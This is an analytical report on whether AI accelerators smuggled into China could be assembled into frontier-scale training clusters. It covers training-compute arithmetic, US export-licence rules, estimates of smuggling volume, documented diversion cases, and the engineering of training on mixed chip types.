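# Whether smuggled AI chips can be assembled into frontier-scale training clusters

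## What is a frontier-scale training cluster, and what counts as a smuggled chip?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. According to a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the restrictions are meant to limit the computing power that companies based in China can use to develop frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their day. Some restricted chips still reach China because intermediaries buy them where the sale is legal and then ship them there. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that the smuggled total is equivalent to about 452,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a very wide margin of error.

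Training a leading AI model takes thousands of chips, and at the top end hundreds of thousands, all working on the same calculation at the same time. It also takes a fast network, a great deal of power and cooling, and people who can keep the cluster running. How much of this a buyer of smuggled chips can obtain is disputed.

### From one chip to a cluster

An accelerator, also called an AI chip or GPU, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Two successive Nvidia generations matter here, Hopper and the newer Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which have the same arithmetic speed but different memory, and the H800 and H20, which Nvidia cut down to fit earlier versions of the export rules. Blackwell includes the B200 and B300, and the GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell chips with an Nvidia general-purpose processor.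 *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 as performing 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and drawing 700 watts, and the B200 as performing 2,250 trillion and drawing 1,000 watts. Both chips run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for training.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B200 is worth about 2.3 on the figures above (ChinaTalk uses 2.5). The unit is crude because it ignores memory and the links between chips. An H20 counts for only about 0.15, but according to the same article, its fast memory arguably makes it better than an H100 at running trained models.

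Buyers rarely handle accelerators one at a time. The usual building block for Hopper is an eight-GPU server, built to Nvidia's HGX design, in which very fast links called NVLink connect the accelerators. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, put the price of one server at a few hundred thousand dollars. With Blackwell, Nvidia also began to sell the NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack costing several million dollars, in which NVLink connects 72 chips so closely that they act almost as one machine. Engineers call the links inside a server or rack the scale-up network.

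A cluster is many servers or racks joined by a second, slower network, called the scale-out network, which consists of switches, network cards, cables and optical parts. NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes a second in and out of an H100, counting both directions. In the clusters that Patel and Nishball describe, the scale-out network gives each H100 about 400 gigabits a second each way, roughly a ninth of NVLink's speed. Anyone who trains a large model therefore has to divide the work so that the heaviest traffic stays inside the server or rack.

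### How tightly training joins the chips

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. In pretraining, the first and usually the longest phase of training, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of text, the training software adjusts every weight slightly to improve the predictions. Each such round is called a step. All the chips have to finish their share of a step, exchange results and arrive at the same new weights before the next step can begin. This synchronization makes the work a coherent training run, but it also means that one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

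The chips also have to share the model itself, because it is too big for any of them. Patel and Nishball's example is a model of 1.8 trillion parameters, their figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. Its weights, together with the bookkeeping that training requires, take up as much as 10.8 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 135 of them merely to hold the thing. Developers split the work in several ways at once:

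- Tensor parallelism cuts each layer of the model across several chips, which then have to exchange intermediate results several times per layer. Only NVLink is normally fast enough for this, so it stays within a server or rack.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a different set of layers and passes the results along the line. The traffic is heavy but bearable over a good scale-out network.
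- Data parallelism runs complete copies of the model side by side on different batches of text and adds up their proposed changes to the weights once per step. It needs the least communication, and developers use it to connect the more distant parts of a cluster.

An eight-GPU server can therefore handle the most demanding part of the job as shipped. For a large model, though, most of the difficulty is in the remaining work, which one server cannot do alone.

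Reinforcement learning, which usually follows pretraining, doesn't require all the chips to be tightly connected. The model generates many answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics or programming. A grader scores the answers, and the training software adjusts the weights to make good ones more likely. Much of the chips' time goes into generating answers. Separate groups of chips can do this, and they need only an updated copy of the weights every so often. Updating the weights still requires a tightly connected cluster, though it can be a smaller one.

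Inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers for users, requires even less communication between servers. The chips that hold one copy of the model must work closely together, but separate copies don't need to communicate. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a single server of eight B200s, which has about 1.5 terabytes of memory. An operator with a thousand such servers could spread them over fifty cities and serve customers from all of them. The same servers would be close to useless for a large pretraining run until someone brought them together and connected them.

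### From training compute to a number of chips

A simple rule gives the amount of arithmetic in a pretraining run:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips do per active parameter for each token of training text. Processing the token takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to change the weights afterwards takes about four more. Only active parameters count because many current models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training text needs 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. One with a trillion active parameters and about 167 trillion tokens needs 10^27.

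To turn this into chips, divide by what one chip gets through in the time available:

number of chips = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic speed that a training run uses. It is always well below 100 percent, since chips wait for data, for each other and for repairs. According to Patel and Nishball, AI laboratories training models with a trillion parameters or more in mid-2024 were reaching up to 35 percent on H100s with 8-bit numbers, and 40 percent with 16-bit numbers.

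At 35 percent utilisation, a developer would need about 82,000 B200s to finish a run of 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Doubling Blablová and Rahman's 16-bit figure gives each chip a peak of 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, so at that utilisation it performs about 1.2 × 10^22 operations in the 90 days. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations would need about 2,450 chips. The table adds a size in between and covers H100s and clusters that run inefficiently.

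| Training compute | B200s at 35% utilisation | H100s at 35% | B200s at 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 10^25 | 2,450 | 5,600 | 4,300 |
| 3 × 10^26 | 24,500 | 56,000 | 43,000 |
| 10^27 | 82,000 | 186,000 | 143,000 |

The formula gives a sensible answer for GPT-4. Patel and Nishball estimate that training it took 2.15 × 10^25 operations on about 20,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper, over 90 to 100 days. With their figure for the cluster's peak speed, the formula implies utilisation of 40 to 44 percent, which is high but believable for 16-bit training.

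The 35 percent figure is a good result that well-equipped laboratories achieved on Hopper chips, and applying it to Blackwell is an assumption. A developer who can wait 180 days needs half as many chips. The rule also covers only one successful pretraining run. A company needs more chips in total than the table suggests, because it also has to run reinforcement learning, smaller experiments before a big run, and runs that fail, but the extra chips do not all have to be in the same cluster.

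### Three sizes of cluster

It helps to sort clusters by order of magnitude, counted in H100-equivalents so that a Blackwell chip weighs more than a Hopper one.

Thousands of H100-equivalents are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 was trained at this scale, since its 20,000 A100s equal only about 6,000 H100s. The recent leading Chinese open models (those whose weights anyone can download) most likely were too, though this is an approximation because developers do not always publish the figures needed to calculate it. Blablová and Rahman noted in July 2025 that the training runs Huawei had disclosed on its own Ascend chips also used only several thousand of them.

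Tens of thousands of chips make a training run of 10^26 operations or somewhat more feasible. At least one Chinese company, Meituan, says it has trained a model on a cluster of that size using only domestic chips. It reports a one-trillion-parameter model and 50,000 accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the technical plausibility of this as an open question. Even if the claim is true, the chip count may overstate the cluster's computing power. If the chips were similar to Huawei's Ascend 910B or 910C, ChinaTalk's figures imply that they would equal between 17,000 and 38,000 H100s.

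A training run of 10^27 operations takes hundreds of thousands of chips, and the largest American sites now operate at this scale. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Of the data centres it tracks, the five with the most computing power in late 2026 are all in the United States.

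| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2 for a single training run lasting 90 days, at 35 percent utilisation, it could do about 8 × 10^27 operations. It almost certainly doesn't, since Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists the coding company Cursor and Anthropic as users of the site alongside SpaceXAI. Epoch AI also warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that operators can divide a data centre among many jobs and users, and that about one in five of its power estimates is likely to be off by more than a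 factor of 1.4. It counts buildings up to roughly 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network joins them. The figures in the table are therefore best read as upper limits on what a single training run could use at each site. Even a quarter of any of these figures is well over 100,000 H100-equivalents.

The top class also keeps getting larger. In mid-2024 the leading sites had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, and the record has doubled every seven months since August of that year. The big laboratories were then racing to build clusters of 100,000 H100s. Patel and Nishball estimated that the servers alone for such a cluster would cost more than $4 billion and that it would need about 150 megawatts, five times as much as the largest supercomputer at an American national laboratory. Today it would be less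 than a tenth the size of Colossus 2. The meaning of "frontier-scale" therefore depends on the year. A smuggled cluster that would have matched the leaders in 2024 would now be far smaller than theirs, but still large enough to train a very capable model.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei's own chips and 170 megawatts of power. Epoch put Alibaba's Zhangbei site at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. China evidently has the power and buildings for a cluster of roughly this size.

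### Which chips need a licence

Every chip discussed here at or above the level of the H100 needs a US licence for export to China, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, treats applications differently depending on the chip. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved the H200 and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, that shipments to China will not exceed half of what it has shipped to users in the United States, and that an independent American laboratory will test the goods. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a "total processing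 performance" below 21,000. The latter is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H200 scores about 15,800. The B200, a Blackwell chip, scores 36,000 and has a bandwidth of 8,000, so the presumption of denial still applies to it, although the rule does not mention Blackwell by name.

Permission has not led to a steady flow of H200s. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), the bureau approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped". China also requires import licences, which it issues case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent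 only in August, and most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Betz (2026) noted in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company has also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast. For now, a Chinese company has no realistic legal way to get Blackwell chips on Chinese soil, and can get H200s legally in principle but not reliably in practice.

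### Smuggled chips and offshore compute

In this report, a smuggled chip is an accelerator that somebody physically moved into China without the required US licence. The crucial step is usually diversion, in which chips sold to a permitted buyer, such as a data-centre company in Southeast Asia, end up with a forbidden one. The model number alone often doesn't show whether a chip was smuggled, because that depends on how it got to China. For example, an H200 that came in through a shell company is smuggled, even if it is identical to one that Tencent received under licence in 2026.

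The presence of Nvidia chips in a Chinese data centre is therefore weak evidence of smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the October 2022 controls and about 116,000 H800s in the following year. The H800 computes about as fast as an H100 but has slower links between chips, and the US allowed its sale to China until October 2023. Chinese customers then bought about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025. A model trained on H800s may have used only legally bought chips, whereas one trained on B200s inside China almost certainly used smuggled ones.

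Smuggled chips do not include offshore compute, which consists of accelerators outside China that Chinese companies use from China, either by renting them or by owning them through affiliates. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for offshore compute is about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its figure for smuggled chips. The US press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) also distinguishes remote access from physical shipment, although large-scale remote access can require a licence as of 19 November 2026.

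Whether smuggled chips can be assembled into large clusters is a separate question from whether Chinese companies can use large clusters abroad. News reports and political speeches often call the chips in both cases "banned chips", which may not matter for estimating China's total computing power. But a data centre in Malaysia can buy its network from the usual suppliers and call the manufacturer when something breaks. A Chinese company that trains a large model there has shown that its engineers can run a big cluster, but not that anyone can build one from smuggled chips. ChinaTalk says it is unclear how useful the smuggled chips in its count are for large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them and outsiders don't know how well other engineers can.

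Opinions on that point fall roughly into three camps. The most dismissive camp thinks smuggled clusters do not work, because a modern cluster depends on parts, software and service that only the manufacturer and its partners supply. A more moderate camp thinks smuggled chips work well enough, but only for inference and small training runs, since they arrive in small lots and end up with many owners. The most alarmed camp thinks smuggled chips already support serious training, including the training of some of China's best models.

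## Do smuggled chips reach one buyer in large enough lots?

Most orders that journalists and prosecutors have described are small, from a few hundred chips to a couple of thousand, which fits the more moderate camp's view. But two cases, each involving tens of thousands of chips, account for most of the reported smuggling. Nobody has shown publicly who in China received the chips in either case, and in one of them it isn't certain that the chips went to China.

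### How many chips come in

The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. About 480,000 of these H100-equivalents arrived in 2025, as about 280,000 chips, roughly half of them Blackwells.

Epoch AI reached its figure by combining two estimates. One starts with diversion outside China. The known cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It guessed from what is known about tax evasion and corporate fraud that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, most likely about a quarter. This method gives an estimate of about 530,000.

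The other method starts with resale inside China and multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a broker, which brought the estimate to about 700,000 chips.

Two other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips entered China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI's figure for that year is 169,000. ChinaTalk's total is 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It is lower than Epoch AI's total largely because it assumes fewer Blackwell chips. The overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because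 ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS.

Customs records offer a more independent check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole gap were smuggled servers, they would contain roughly 100,000 chips at the average value per chip in Epoch AI's largest case. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese customs, but exporters have a strong reason to hide them from Malaysian customs. At least one server found in Shanghai seems to have taken this route. Its manufacturer had shipped it to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's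 *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026).

Still, trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as when goods pass through a third port, and Juniewicz says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling. A two-year total for a whole country also can't show whether the servers went to a few buyers or hundreds.

### What the known orders look like

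The table lists the best-documented lots, from small to large. Only the Hao Global figure is based on an admission. The others are based on press reports, criminal charges or suspicions, and courts have not yet ruled on most of them.

| Case | Size | Standing of the evidence | Final user in China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual orders at one Chinese vendor, 2024 | 200–300 chips each | Press report | Various companies |
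| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Admitted in a plea deal | Not known |
| Order arranged by a broker called "William" | 2,400 H100s, $120 million | Press report | One appliance company, unnamed |
| Singapore server case | 917 servers in 41 purchases | Criminal charges; one defendant has pleaded not guilty | Not known |
| Gate of the Era, a Chinese reseller | Almost $400 million in about three months | Press report | Not known |
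| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips missing from an audit | Suspected; the company denies smuggling | Not known |
| Supermicro | $2.5 billion of servers bought by one intermediary | Alleged in an indictment | Several customers, unnamed |

Sales at the bottom of the market are tiny. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in roughly the six months to January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million in total, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. The average shipment was worth about $270,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. C4ADS counted only chips that documents mention explicitly, so it certainly missed a lot.

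Vendors inside China work on a somewhat larger scale. One vendor told the *New York Times* in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. CNAS (2025) found 132 online listings for restricted chips, with an average stock of about 1,200 chips for listings of servers and 400 for listings of loose cards. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same stock.

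William's order is the largest in the table with a single known end user. Quartz, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that the broker handled a $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the customer was a Chinese electrical appliance company, and the order was big enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff. At 35 percent utilisation, 2,400 H100s could do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is 60 percent of what it took to train GPT-4. One such order is therefore enough for a respectable training cluster by 2023 standards, if the buyer can connect the servers.

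However, a large buyer may make many small purchases. In the Singapore case, police allege that two firms obtained 917 servers from the cloud company Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). That averages about 22 servers per transaction, or some 180 chips if each server held eight. Each transaction alone would have looked like an ordinary order from the scattered market, but together they may have involved more than 7,000 chips. Chua (2026) reported in *Nvidia chips case* that investigators believe the servers went on to Malaysia, but as of July 2026 they were still saying only that the servers might contain Nvidia AI chips.

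Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur's main airport give an idea of how large one consignment can be. On 5 June 2026, customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). On 15 October they found another 30, worth $12.2 million. Officials have not disclosed how many chips each server held, but if each held eight, the consignments contained 576 and 240 chips, about what a Chinese vendor might sell to one or two customers. Each October server was worth more than twice as much as a June one, so the October servers probably contained newer chips, or more of them.

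Customs officials believe the same syndicate was behind both shipments and three other attempts, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). They have said only that the servers were bound for another Asian country. The five attempts could have been deliveries to five customers or instalments of one large order.

### How many orders make a cluster

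The next table compares these lots with the clusters needed for training runs of 3 × 10^25, 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations, again assuming each run lasts 90 days at 35 percent utilisation. The shares are of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 of 480,000 H100-equivalents, with a low end of 189,000. The order of 512 B200s comes from the Supermicro case.

| Cluster, in H100-equivalents | Share of 2025 inflow | Share if the low end is right | Orders of 250 H100s | Orders of 512 B200s | Orders of 2,400 H100s |
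| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,600 | 1.2% | 3% | 22 | 5 | 2–3 |
| 56,000 | 12% | 30% | 224 | 48 | 23 |
| 186,000 | 39% | 98% | 744 | 160 | 78 |

A buyer could easily get enough smuggled chips for the smallest cluster. It would take about one in every 80 H100-equivalents smuggled that year, and a handful of the larger orders would supply them. Someone has very likely done this already.

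Epoch AI's range for a vendor's yearly sales is wide, and its midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about 1,600 chips. At that rate, a buyer building a cluster of 56,000 H100s would need everything that 35 vendors sold in a year, out of perhaps 75 in China. The largest cluster would take more vendors than exist. With B200s, the buyer would need fewer than half as many chips and vendors, but would still be competing with every other customer in China for the most sought-after chip on the market.

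A large total of smuggled chips doesn't imply a large cluster. The 480,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in during 2025 could have gone into 85 clusters of 5,600 each, with none in the next size class. They also arrived over twelve months, so a company that wanted a large share of them would have had to leave expensive chips idle while it waited for more, or start with a smaller cluster and extend it. Even if all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025 were in one cluster, it would have less than half the computing power of Colossus 2.

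### The cases that are too big for a scattered market

The calculation above assumes that the vendors and their customers are typical. The Supermicro case suggests that they may account for only part of the trade. Supermicro is an American company that builds servers around Nvidia chips. In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China, but did not charge the company. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a firm in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, posing as the end user. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

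Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion represents about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, though it says only half of them may have reached China. At the same average value, the $510 million represents about 16,000 chips, or 29,000 H100-equivalents. If prosecutors are right, one channel moved enough computing power in a few weeks for a cluster of tens of thousands of H100-equivalents.

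Some evidence supports the claim that the chips did not stay in Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, identifies the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok firm, based on press reports. He notes that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

The Chinese end of the operation is much less clear. The Justice Department refers to customers and brokers in the plural, and to several delivery locations in China. The only order whose size is public was modest. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) reports that in early 2025 the co-founder promised a manager at the intermediary that "all your 512 x B200", or 64 eight-GPU servers, could ship by February. The $2.5 billion could well be a long series of such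 orders for different clients. Even if it were split equally among ten clients, each would have received between 7,000 and 14,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for the smallest cluster in the table. With two or three clients, each would have received tens of thousands.

The evidence on Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, is weaker. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, mostly to rent out as offshore compute. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s if most were Blackwells, as Epoch AI assumes. Epoch AI's model allows for any number of them, from zero to 50,000, having reached China.

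Nvidia has since said that it visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, Grunewald notes, but it has not said how many it found there. Nvidia also told US officials that it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. The US government confirmed a criminal investigation into Megaspeed in November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Malaysia's prime minister said there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved chips out of the country, though his trade ministry was still checking, according to Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*.

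Megaspeed's imports show how large a lot one intermediary can get. Stanciuc cites Malaysian trade records from a Bloomberg investigation that list at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025 alone, equivalent to about 40,000 H100s. There is no public evidence that this shipment went on to China, but if a company like this diverted its stock, its customers would not need to buy from many small vendors.

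Two people who know Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That would be about half of all the chips in Epoch AI's estimate through 2025. Grunewald says it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's purchases. The figure deserves less weight than the Supermicro charges because it comes from two anonymous sources and has no public breakdown by buyer or year.

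Supermicro and Megaspeed together account for almost 90 percent of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of known diversion cases. Their share of actual smuggling may be smaller, because a scheme worth billions is easier to notice than a suitcase of chips. But reporting can also miss large buyers. Journalists find vendors because vendors advertise, whereas a large company that imports chips through its own front firm has no need to, and Epoch AI acknowledges that outsiders would struggle to learn of such arrangements. The evidence for a scattered market therefore comes mainly from the part of the trade where small buyers are to be expected.

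Both large cases relied on intermediaries in Southeast Asia, which could take delivery of big legal orders. New rules may make that harder. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* reports that on 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued rules that require licences for chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. If the rules cut off the big intermediaries, a Chinese company that wants a large cluster will have to buy it piecemeal from the small vendors, whose resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's. It will also have to take what they have in stock, which in 2025 included servers from Supermicro, Dell and Asus and more than one generation of chips.

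## Can chips of different kinds work on one training run?

A buyer who builds a cluster from small lots will probably end up with both Hopper and Blackwell chips, in servers from several makers. Researchers have trained single models on more varied mixtures of up to about 2,400 chips. They lost little speed when they divided the work well among the chips, but more than half when they divided it badly. A buyer can also avoid this slowdown by running each job on one kind of chip.

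### How a training run divides the work

A large run combines the data, pipeline and tensor parallelism introduced earlier. With eight-GPU servers, each copy of the model typically occupies a chain of servers, each holding some of the layers. Each copy divides its share of the text into portions called micro-batches. The first server in the chain processes a micro-batch, passes the result on and starts on the next one. Servers further along are idle until the first results reach them. These idle periods, called bubbles, take up a smaller share of the step when there are more micro-batches.

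Mixture-of-experts models add expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips. Experts are parts of the model that only some tokens use. For each token, a small part of the model picks a few experts, and the software sends the token to the chips that hold them. Some experts receive more tokens than others, so the load can be uneven even on identical chips.

Chips wait for each other inside the server, along the chain, and at the end of each training step. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists identical accelerators among the basic assumptions of standard large-scale training. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the cluster's speed is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of the slowest one.

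### A thousand H100s and a thousand B200s

Suppose a buyer has 1,000 H100s and 1,000 B200s. At the 16-bit speeds given earlier, one B200 is as fast as 2.275 H100s, so the combined speed of all the chips equals that of 3,275 H100s. If every chip gets the same amount of work, the B200s spend 56 percent of each step waiting for the H100s. The cluster is then only as fast as 2,000 H100s and wastes 39 percent of its combined speed. The buyer would do better to leave out the H100s, since the B200s alone are as fast as 2,275 H100s.

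| Division of the work | Speed of the run, in H100s | Share of combined speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares | 2,000 | 61% |
| B200s only, H100s free for other jobs | 2,275 | 69% |
| Shares in proportion to speed, 10% lost in practice | 2,950 | 90% |
| Shares in proportion to speed, no losses | 3,275 | 100% |

The developer can give the B200s more work in two main ways. One is to run each copy of the model on a single kind of chip and divide the text unevenly between the copies. Of every 1,000 passages in a batch, the copies on B200s would process 695 and the copies on H100s 305. The other is to divide the model's layers unevenly. In a model with 80 layers, the B200s would hold 56 and the H100s 24, and rounding to whole layers would slow training by less than 1 percent. Rounding has a larger effect when the model is split into more stages. In *ETH*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give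 the example of a model split into eight stages of five layers each, where moving a single layer changes a stage's load by 20 percent.

Splitting layers unevenly can also strain memory, because a chip that takes on more layers has to store them. The H100 and B200 are well matched because the B200 has about 2.3 times the H100's memory and about 2.3 times its speed. The H20 is a much worse match for the H100, with only 15 percent of its speed but more memory, 96 gigabytes according to Meng, Sun and Zhu (2026), in *MemX*. An H100 should therefore take nearly seven layers for every one on an H20, despite having less memory.

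Meng and colleagues also trained a small model on chips from two vendors, where the faster chip had half as much memory as the other. When they divided the model's layers according to chip speed, the faster chips ran out of memory. Dividing the layers according to memory worked, but the run reached only 35 percent of the chips' combined speed, which was slower than either kind on its own. The faster chip was 17 percent faster on paper but about 1.9 times as fast on the actual model, partly because its software was better. Engineers therefore have to measure each kind of chip on the model they want to train before they divide its layers.

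Dividing the text avoids most of the memory problems, because a copy needs no more memory to process 50 micro-batches than to process 20. Yu and colleagues tested this approach on mixtures of Huawei's Ascend chips. When they trained a model of 175 billion parameters with earlier software, which divided layers, the slowest chips took up to 1.92 times as long as the fastest, and up to 32 percent of the computing power went unused. Their own system, which mainly divides text, trained up to twice as fast as the earlier software. Text can also be divided much more finely than layers, and they calculate that a batch for DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of late 2024, contained at least 251 times as many passages as the model had layers.

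### Other differences between lots

Hopper and Blackwell chips can both calculate with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, but only Blackwell has circuits for 4-bit ones. A mixed run would normally have to use a format that both support, so it would lose any gain from 4-bit training. The older A100 also lacks support for the 8-bit floating-point format.

Link speeds differ too. Compared with an H100, NVLink is twice as fast on a B200 and less than half as fast on an H800. These differences are less of a problem if tensor parallelism stays inside each eight-GPU server, because a server contains only one kind of chip. The chips that constantly exchange data then all have links of the same speed.

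The server's manufacturer makes some difference. The board that carries the eight accelerators follows Nvidia's design, but Supermicro, Dell and Asus choose their own processors, internal wiring and network cards. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much server layout can matter when servers with different kinds of chips are connected. Sending each chip's traffic through the network card best placed for it, rather than through another card in the same server, raised the transfer speed by 74 percent in one pairing and 90 percent in another. A technician can select the best card in the settings, but has to do so separately for each server model.

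Firmware, the low-level software stored on chips, network cards and server boards, may also come in different versions. Mismatched versions can cause faults that are hard to trace. The usual remedy is to install the same version everywhere, which requires access to the updates.

All these chips come from Nvidia and run the same programming and communication software. Mixing them with Huawei's Ascend chips would be harder, because engineers have to bridge the two brands' separate communication software and the same multiplication can give slightly different results on each brand. Tang and colleagues trained a model separately on four kinds of non-Nvidia chip and compared its errors with those of the same model trained on A100s. The average difference was between 0.4 and 1.2 percent, within their limit of 1.5 percent, but they first had to write tools to check and align the calculations.

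### Experiments on mixed clusters

In *HETHUB*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined 128 AMD chips with 640 from an unnamed maker. Giving the faster chips more of the model's layers cut the time per step from 507 to 412 milliseconds. At best, this mixture reached 92 percent of the speed that the two kinds of chip would have reached separately. The abstract's higher figure, 97.49 percent, comes from a different mixture.

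In the more ambitious H2 experiments at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Tang and colleagues used 256 chips of each of four kinds to train a model with 100 billion parameters. They first trained it on each kind separately and added up the speeds. A cluster combining the four kinds reached 77 percent of that total with the same batch size as the separate runs, and 104 percent with a batch four times as large.

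A mixed cluster can outperform the combined results of its chips used separately if each type is badly suited to the model on its own. The chip with the highest rated speed had only 32 gigabytes of memory, so when used alone it had to keep some of its data in the server's ordinary memory, which is slow. In the mixed cluster, chips with more memory handled the early layers, which need the most memory. H100s and B200s train well on their own, so mixing them has less benefit.

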